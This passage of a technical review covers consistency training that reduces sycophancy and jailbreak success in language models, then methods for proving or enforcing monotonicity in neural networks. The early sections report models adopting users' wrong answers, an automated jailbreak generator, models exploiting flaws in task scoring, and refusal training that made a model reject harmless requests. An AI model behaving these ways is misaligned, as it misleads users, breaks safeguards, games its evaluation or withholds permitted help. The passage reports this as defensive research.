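| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The stored answers have to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the older GPT-3.5, its MMLU score fell to 66.4% and it resisted wrong suggestions less often.

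The same methods have been tested against jailbreaks, which hide a harmful request inside a role-play or other distracting text. Training on stored refusals cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while the activation penalty only reduced it to 52.2%. But training on stored refusals also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. On one test, the share of these it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

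Han and colleagues compared training on stored answers with their own method, the gap penalty, on three newer models. The models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on stored answers and 8.1% after training with the gap penalty. Most of that 8.1% is probably ordinary error, since with the gap penalty the cue raised the rate at which models chose the suggested answer by only 1 to 3 points. Training on stored answers also lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points on three tests of general ability, while the gap penalty lowered them by no more than about 7. The gap penalty takes more computation, because the model must write new answers at every step.

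They also trained a separate language model to write jailbreaks against each defended model, as a textual version of adversarial search. It succeeded about 97% of the time against undefended models and almost never against those trained with the gap penalty. The gap penalty's advantage over stored answers is hard to estimate, because the paper's abstract reports that stored answers stopped 87% of attacks on average, while its results section reports about 95%.

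### Cues absent from training

The sycophancy tests above used new questions but the same kind of cue as in training. Chua and colleagues also tested eight other kinds. They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue favoured it. This difference fell from 23% to 3% for the trained cue, and from 43% to 27% on average for the other eight. Training on the model's own answers to questions without cues reduced that average only to 38%.

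The results vary widely between cues. Asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-3.5 abandon a correct answer 50% of the time before training and 17% after. The effect of an argument for a wrong answer fell only from 67% to 59%, and the effect of changing the order of two options only from 51% to 49%. Chua and colleagues suggest that the order effect is harder to reduce because the prompt contains no biasing text to ignore. Training on dozens of paraphrases of one cue reduced the average effect of the other eight cues by 37%, compared with 20% when training used a single version.

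Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found worse results in a stricter comparison, reported in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models with four methods on the same 1,213 questions, always placing the cue before the question, and counted how often a cue turned a correct answer into the suggested wrong one. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its last column compares the percentage reductions for cues at the start and end of the prompt.

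| Method | Fall for the trained cue | Fall for five other kinds | Reduction at the start minus reduction at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 20 points | 0 points | 93 points |
| Activation gap | 32 points | 10 points | 85 points |
| Attention gap | 28 points | 7 points | 87 points |
| Matching answer rates | 51 points | 23 points | 36 points |

The last method rewards the model for giving the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it. The other three methods did little or nothing to counter a cue at the end of the prompt. Similarly, Monteiro and colleagues found that monotonicity held in the region where training had applied the penalty.

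Chua and colleagues varied the position of the cue, which may partly explain their better results. When Gupta and colleagues also varied it, training on stored answers worked for cues at the end of the prompt too, though on Llama it then worked only half as well for cues at the start.

The study's other model, Gemma, partly obeyed the rule by ignoring the input. After training to match answer rates, it answered D to 54% of plain questions. A model that favours D appears to resist every cue for A, B or C. Under a stricter count that accounted for this, the method removed only 10% of the cue's effect at the end of the prompt.

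### Consistent answers can be wrong

A perfectly consistent model is only as accurate as it was on the plain questions. In the training data of Gupta and colleagues, the stored answers were right 45% of the time for Gemma and 53% for Llama. The cue named the correct answer in 239 of the training questions. Gemma's stored answer disagreed with the cue in 144 of those, so training on them taught Gemma to reject a correct suggestion.

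All four methods made models less willing to accept correct suggestions. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This happens because the rule treats a user's opinion as irrelevant, when it is sometimes good evidence. Gupta and colleagues tried using the right answers to decide which stored answers to keep or correct, but this mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of suggestion.

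If the original model behaves badly enough, consistency training can make it worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani first made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic questions in which the user was always right. Consistency training then made the models confirm wrong answers more often, by 10.0 points with stored answers and 18.8 points with the activation penalty. The increase with stored answers could be due to chance, because sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs. The result for the activation penalty is more secure, since sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20.

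Africa and Mani explain that these models' answers to plain questions were often sycophantic already. This explanation may be incomplete, because the plain question in their published example contains no opinion to agree with. The same methods also reduced by about 50 points another fault, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, so they do not always make a bad starting model worse.

Irpan and colleagues guarded against this problem in their jailbreak training by keeping only the requests that the model refused when asked directly. Consistency training does not need correct answers, but someone still has to check that the model behaves well on the plain prompts.

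## Proving that a trained network is monotonic

Nobody can test a language model on every possible text, but for a small network with numerical inputs, a solver can either prove that the rule holds or find a pair of inputs that breaks it.

Plotting a network's output against one feature at a time can miss violations of monotonicity, even when there are only a few features. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu and colleagues used a monotonicity penalty to train a network on the COMPAS data about reoffending. They took one person's record and plotted the predicted risk against each of the four features that should raise it. All four plots looked monotonic, but the network predicted a higher risk for another input with lower values of these features. The plots missed this violation because it appeared only when several features changed together.

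### Turning a network into linear constraints

Computers can quickly find numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, or show that there are none. Most of a ReLU network is already linear, because each unit starts by computing a weighted sum s of its inputs. The exception is the next step, y = max(0, s). To describe it with linear constraints, one adds a variable z that must be either 0 (the unit is off) or 1 (the unit is on), and requires

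y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·z, and y ≤ s − l·(1 − z).

Here u and l are the highest and lowest values that s can take in the region. When z is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal s. When z is 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second then requires s to be 0 or less.

Checking whether a pair of inputs breaks monotonicity means comparing the network's outputs on both. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) therefore places two copies of the network side by side, one for x and one for x′. The solver then searches for a case where x′ has a higher value of the chosen feature, all other features are equal, and f(x) > f(x′). Any solution is a violating pair, and if there is none, the network is monotonic in that feature. For a threshold rule, only the condition on the inputs changes, so that x lies below the constant and x′ above it.

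For a network with one hidden layer, Liu and colleagues use a shorter encoding based on slopes. Such a network computes a sum of terms a·ReLU(s), one for each hidden unit. If w is a unit's weight on the chosen input, the unit adds a·w to the slope when it is on and nothing when it is off. The slope is therefore the sum of a·w·z over all units, which is linear in the on/off variables z. The solver finds the lowest slope in the region, and the rule holds if that slope is zero or more.

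Take f(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 2) − 2·ReLU(x − 5), with x between 0 and 10.

| First unit | Second unit | Slope | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | x below 2 |
| on | off | 3 | x between 2 and 5 |
| on | on | 1 | x above 5 |
| off | on | −2 | nowhere |

The last row cannot occur, because x cannot be both below 2 and above 5. The lowest possible slope is therefore 0, so f never falls. If the second unit were ReLU(x − 1), the slope would be −2 between 1 and 2, and the proof would fail.

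The signs of the weights alone would not have been enough to prove the network monotonic, because one unit contributes a negative slope. The same was true of the networks that Liu and colleagues verified. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from monotonic inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

### Why the search becomes hard

Once the state of every unit is known, only linear constraints remain. But 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

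Solvers rule out most of these combinations in large groups. They first let each z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and gives a lower bound on the slope. If the bound is zero or more, the proof is finished. Otherwise, they choose a unit and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. In the example above, the first bound is −0.875, but splitting the first unit into two cases is enough to finish the proof. If that unit is on, the slope is at least 3 − 2 = 1. If it is off, x is at most 2, so the second unit must also be off and the slope is 0.

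No known method of proving monotonicity is fast for every network. Wurm (2025) proves that checking a rule in a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for four kinds of rule: limits on single inputs and outputs, limits on weighted sums, rules that apply when a given number of conditions hold, and monotonicity rules.

A later paper by Wurm illustrates the difficulty with a logic puzzle, a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" that must all be true. A fairly small ReLU network, with about four units per variable and two per clause, can compute a number g that is zero for every input if the puzzle has no solution and reaches 1 if it has one. The construction then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(g − t). If g is always zero, so is the output, but if g is positive for some input, raising t from 0 lowers the output there. The network is therefore monotonic in t, meaning that its output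 never falls as t rises, exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast check that worked for every network could therefore also quickly tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

This is a result about the worst case. Trained networks rarely encode logic puzzles, and many could be much easier to verify.

The slope encoding is also harder to use on deep networks. With several hidden layers, the slope is a sum over all paths through the network, and each path contributes a product of on/off variables. Liu and colleagues considered giving each path its own variable, but three hidden layers of 20 units have 20³ = 8,000 paths from a single input. They expected that solvers would not be able to handle a network of this size within an hour. The encoding with two copies of the network needs only two on/off variables per unit, or 120 here, though even that can be too many.

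### Raising λ until the proof succeeds

Liu and colleagues combined the solver with a penalty in a loop:

1. Train the network with λ = 1 and a squared penalty on negative slopes at uniformly random points.
2. Have the solver compute the lowest slope in the region, or a lower bound on it.
3. If the result is zero or more, stop. Otherwise, multiply λ by 10 and train again.

The number of paths grows rapidly in deeper networks, so they cut the network into blocks of two layers, then penalised and verified each block separately. If every block is monotonic, so is the whole network. The reverse is not true, because two blocks that each compute −x would both fail the check, yet joined together they compute x, which is increasing. Training must therefore enforce a stricter condition than monotonicity of the whole network.

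The proof covers every combination of values in the region, including combinations that no real person could have. This makes the guarantee strong, but training may have to remove violations that would not affect any real applicant.

### The safety margin and its sign

In the earlier straight-line example, where the data favoured a slope of −1, a squared penalty left the slope below zero for every λ, so the loop would never end. Real networks had the same problem, so Liu and colleagues added a small positive constant b to the penalty as a safety margin.

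A penalty of max(0, b − slope)² would solve the problem, since it is zero only when the slope is at least b. In the straight-line example, the best slope becomes (λb − 1)/(λ + 1), which is non-negative when λ is at least 1/b. The table shows the slope that minimises the total loss when b is 0.1, both for this penalty and for the formula printed in the paper, which does not penalise slopes down to −b.

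| λ | No margin | max(0, b − slope)² | max(b, −slope)², as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 100 | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

With the printed formula, raising λ from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing, and the result is worse than with no margin. The trained networks passed verification, so the code presumably used a different formula, perhaps the one in the third column.

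### Size, speed and accuracy of the proved networks

The networks had one or three hidden layers. The first layer of each block had 40, 100 or 200 units, and the second layer of a block inside the network had 20. With 100 units in the first layer, the solver took less than 4 seconds on a computer with 48 cores. For the blog data, which have 276 inputs, Liu and colleagues first compressed the non-monotonic inputs to 10 numbers, because random points cannot cover so many dimensions.

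The table compares the networks proved to be monotonic with deep lattice networks and ordinary networks restricted to non-negative weights, both of which are monotonic by construction.

| Dataset | Proved network | Its parameters | Lattice network | Its parameters | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (accuracy) | 68.8% | 23,112 | 67.9% | 31,403 | 67.3% |
| Loan defaults (accuracy) | 65.2% | 8,502 | 65.1% | 29,949 | 65.1% |
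| Blog comments (error) | 0.158 | 8,492 | 0.161 | 27,903 | 0.168 |
| Chest X-rays (accuracy) | 66.3% | 12,792 | 65.4% | 39,949 | 64.7% |

The proved networks were at least as accurate as both alternatives, much smaller than the lattice networks, and the same size as the networks with non-negative weights. But the X-ray comparison is uneven. A large image network turned each X-ray into features, and a small network combined these with the patient's age and number of follow-up examinations. Liu and colleagues trained both networks together for their own method, while the lattice network had to use fixed image features. With fixed features, their method was right only 62.3% of the time, the lowest accuracy of any method they tested.

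They did not include an ordinary network trained without the rule, so these results do not show how much accuracy the proof cost.

### Correcting each prediction with an envelope

A network that fails verification can still give monotonic predictions if a solver corrects each one. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman and colleagues present COMET, a tool that does this. For example, we might require that a network's predicted house price never falls as the number of rooms rises.

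| Rooms | Network | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 230 | 230 | 190 |
| 3 | 210 | 230 | 190 |
| 4 | 190 | 230 | 190 |
| 5 | 260 | 260 | 260 |

The upper envelope gives each house the highest price the network predicts for an otherwise identical house with the same number of rooms or fewer. The lower envelope gives it the lowest price predicted for an otherwise identical house with the same number of rooms or more. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

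The upper envelope is monotonic for any network. The prices considered for a four-room house include all those considered for a three-room house, so their maximum can't be lower. The lower envelope is also monotonic, because it takes the minimum over a set that shrinks as rooms are added, and removing numbers from a set can't lower its minimum.

However, an envelope can spread an error to other predictions. If the network wrongly predicts 900 for a two-room house, the upper envelope raises the prediction for every larger version of that house to at least 900.

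With several monotonic features, the solver has to vary them all together. Suppose a network's output should rise with both of its inputs, and each output is corrected to the highest value found by lowering one input while holding the other fixed. From (3, 5), the two searches find f(1, 5) = 8 and f(3, 3) = 9, so the corrected output is 9. From (7, 5), they find f(1, 5) = 8 and f(7, 2) = 7, so the corrected output falls to 8 even though the first input has risen. Lowering both inputs together from (7, 5) also reaches (3, 3), which prevents the fall.

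### How often the corrections were needed

Sivaraman and colleagues first trained networks without any rule and counted the test points with a violation somewhere in the range of the monotonic features. On Auto MPG, where fuel economy should fall as a car's weight, engine displacement and horsepower rise, up to 54.7% of test cars had a violation. On the heart disease data, where risk should rise with blood pressure and cholesterol, 98.9% of patients had one. These counts include violations of any size, so many could be tiny.

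Accuracy barely changed after correction. The mean squared error on Auto MPG was 9.33 before and between 9.19 and 9.63 after, depending on which features the rule covered. On Boston house prices, the error fell slightly, from 14.37 to 14.19 or 14.02. Accuracy stayed at 85% for heart disease and 84% for predicting income. Nearly every heart patient had a violation, so most of those corrections must have been too small to change the predicted diagnosis.

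On Auto MPG, with a network of three layers of 12 units, each correction took a few seconds, while finding the pair with the largest violation anywhere took 48.29 minutes for a single feature. Correction is faster because the car is already known, so the solver needs only one copy of the network and varies only the monotonic features. The comparison somewhat exaggerates correction's advantage over verification, which only has to establish whether any violating pair exists.

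A few seconds per prediction is acceptable for a loan decision but far too slow for a drone controller. The time also grows with the size of the network.

### Retraining on the violations

COMET also uses the violations as training data. For each training point, the solver finds the two inputs that give the upper and lower envelopes. In a regression task, COMET averages the network's predictions for the training point and these two inputs, then labels all three with the average. For the three-room house above, the houses with two, three and four rooms each get a label of (230 + 210 + 190)/3 = 210. In a classification task, the new inputs take the label of the original training point. This teaches the rule through the ordinary task loss, without a rule penalty.

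Retraining without the envelope reduced the number of test points with violations by 62% on average, but it usually didn't guarantee that the network was monotonic. In the income data, it eliminated the violations at all 84 affected points for one feature, but 700 of 1,903 points still had violations for the other.

Retraining mainly helped by lowering error, from 9.33 to 8.63 on Auto MPG with all three features and from 14.37 to 11.66 on house prices with the crime-rate rule. Adding the envelope to the retrained networks gave errors of 8.81 and 11.07. These are averages over three splits of small datasets, with standard deviations of 2 to 3, so the gains are uncertain. When Sivaraman and colleagues chose the retrained network with the fewest violations instead of the one with the lowest training error, its envelope had a higher error than the original network's.

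### How large a network can a solver verify?

Whether a proof is practical depends more on the network's structure than on its number of parameters. In 2020, verifying a single hidden layer of 100 units took seconds, and Liu and colleagues verified networks with three hidden layers by training every block to be monotonic. For their X-ray model, they could also leave the large image network out of the proof because the patient's age does not pass through it.

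Ordinary deep networks are much harder to prove monotonic. Alif and Afrin (2026), in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, tried an exact solver on networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 units. It did not finish within 90 seconds per rule, even with only 80 on/off variables. A longer limit would probably settle some of these cases, but every extra variable can double the work. Complete proofs of monotonicity for these networks are therefore still practical only up to a few dozen, or perhaps a few hundred, units.

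A proof also applies only to one set of weights. Alif and Afrin study federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train copies of a network on their own data and a server averages the weights. The functions ReLU(2x) and −3·ReLU(2 − x) never decrease as x rises, but averaging their weights gives −ReLU(x/2 + 1), which falls as x rises above −2. The combined network may therefore not be monotonic even if each hospital's network has been proved to be.

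### Networks that cannot break the rule

A network that is monotonic by design needs no solver to prove it. The simplest design allows no negative weights on the paths from the monotonic inputs. With only ReLU units, such a network can only curve upwards in those inputs, so it cannot represent a risk that rises quickly and then levels off. Alif and Afrin solve this by using three activation functions, each on a third of the units: ReLU, its mirror image −ReLU(−s), which curves downwards, and a function that levels off at both ends. These networks stay monotonic when a server averages their weights. They matched the accuracy of unconstrained networks on six tasks and were the only networks in the study that Alif and Afrin could certify.

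*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies the idea to a newer type of network, which learns a separate curve for each connection. A list of numbers sets each curve's shape, and the curve rises if the numbers increase along the list. The network learns the gap between consecutive numbers as an exponential, which is always positive, so training cannot make a curve fall.

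The results were slightly better than those of Liu and colleagues, with 69.6% accuracy on COMPAS against 68.8%, and an error of 0.154 on the blog data against 0.158. As before, the comparison on these real datasets did not include an unconstrained network. The monotonic network did worse than an ordinary one in a test on artificial images, where networks had to compress each image into three numbers and then rebuild it. Its error was 12.1, compared with 5.8 for the ordinary version. However, its three numbers followed the true factors behind the images more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83 against 0.49.

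Krasnov and colleagues also prove that monotonic features can group data in the same way as unrestricted ones, using at most twice as many features. For example, x² is not monotonic between −1 and 1, but it is the difference between x² + 2x and 2x, which both increase. The theorem applies to features that a later step can combine freely, so it does not mean that a network whose output must increase could fit x² if it were twice as large.

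Building a network from monotonic parts can also make other rules easier to prove. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds each network as the difference of two increasing networks, P − Q. The combined network need not be monotonic. When every input lies between known limits, its output cannot exceed P at the upper limits minus Q at the lower limits. Computing such bounds was orders of magnitude faster than with two standard verification methods. The mean R², the share of variation a model explains, was within 0.011 of an unconstrained network's.

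### Moving outputs to the nearest allowed value

Some rules limit which outputs are allowed for a given input. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) enforces these rules by adding a final layer that replaces a forbidden output with the nearest allowed one. Suppose outputs run from 0 to 10, one rule requires an output of at most 3 or at least 6, and another requires at most 4 or at least 7. Together they allow 0 to 3 and 7 to 10. If the network gives 4.5, the layer changes it to 3.

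A linear solver requires a region without gaps, so it cannot handle the gap between 3 and 7. Filling the gap alone would make the network's output, 4.5, acceptable. Pal and Li first attach to each allowed value its distance from the output, then fill the gap. The distance is 1.5 at 3 and 2.5 at 7, so on the straight line between them it is 1.875 at 4.5. The solver minimises this distance and therefore returns 3.

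With this layer, predictions for a simulated cooling system satisfied the rules every time, but each took about 29 milliseconds instead of less than a microsecond. The number of combinations can double with each extra rule that applies, and with ten rules a prediction took 0.92 seconds.

Pal and Li also classified blood cells from gene activity, with rules such as "if this gene is active enough, one of these cell types must be likely". With 12 training cells, the layer raised the average F1 score across cell types from 0.232 to 0.326. With 469 cells, it lowered the score from 0.709 to 0.666, though the scores varied by about 0.08 between runs. According to the paper's main text, the layer satisfied the rules on 100% of cells where the rules did not contradict each other, but the detailed tables give 88% to 95%. With 469 training cells, the rules were satisfied on 88.2% of these cells with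 the layer, 74.2% without the rules and 59.5% with an untuned penalty.

A layer of this kind cannot enforce monotonicity by checking one output at a time. Whether a predicted risk of 0.3 is acceptable for someone who earns $50,000 depends on what the network predicts for the same person at other salaries. COMET therefore has to search other inputs before it can correct a prediction.
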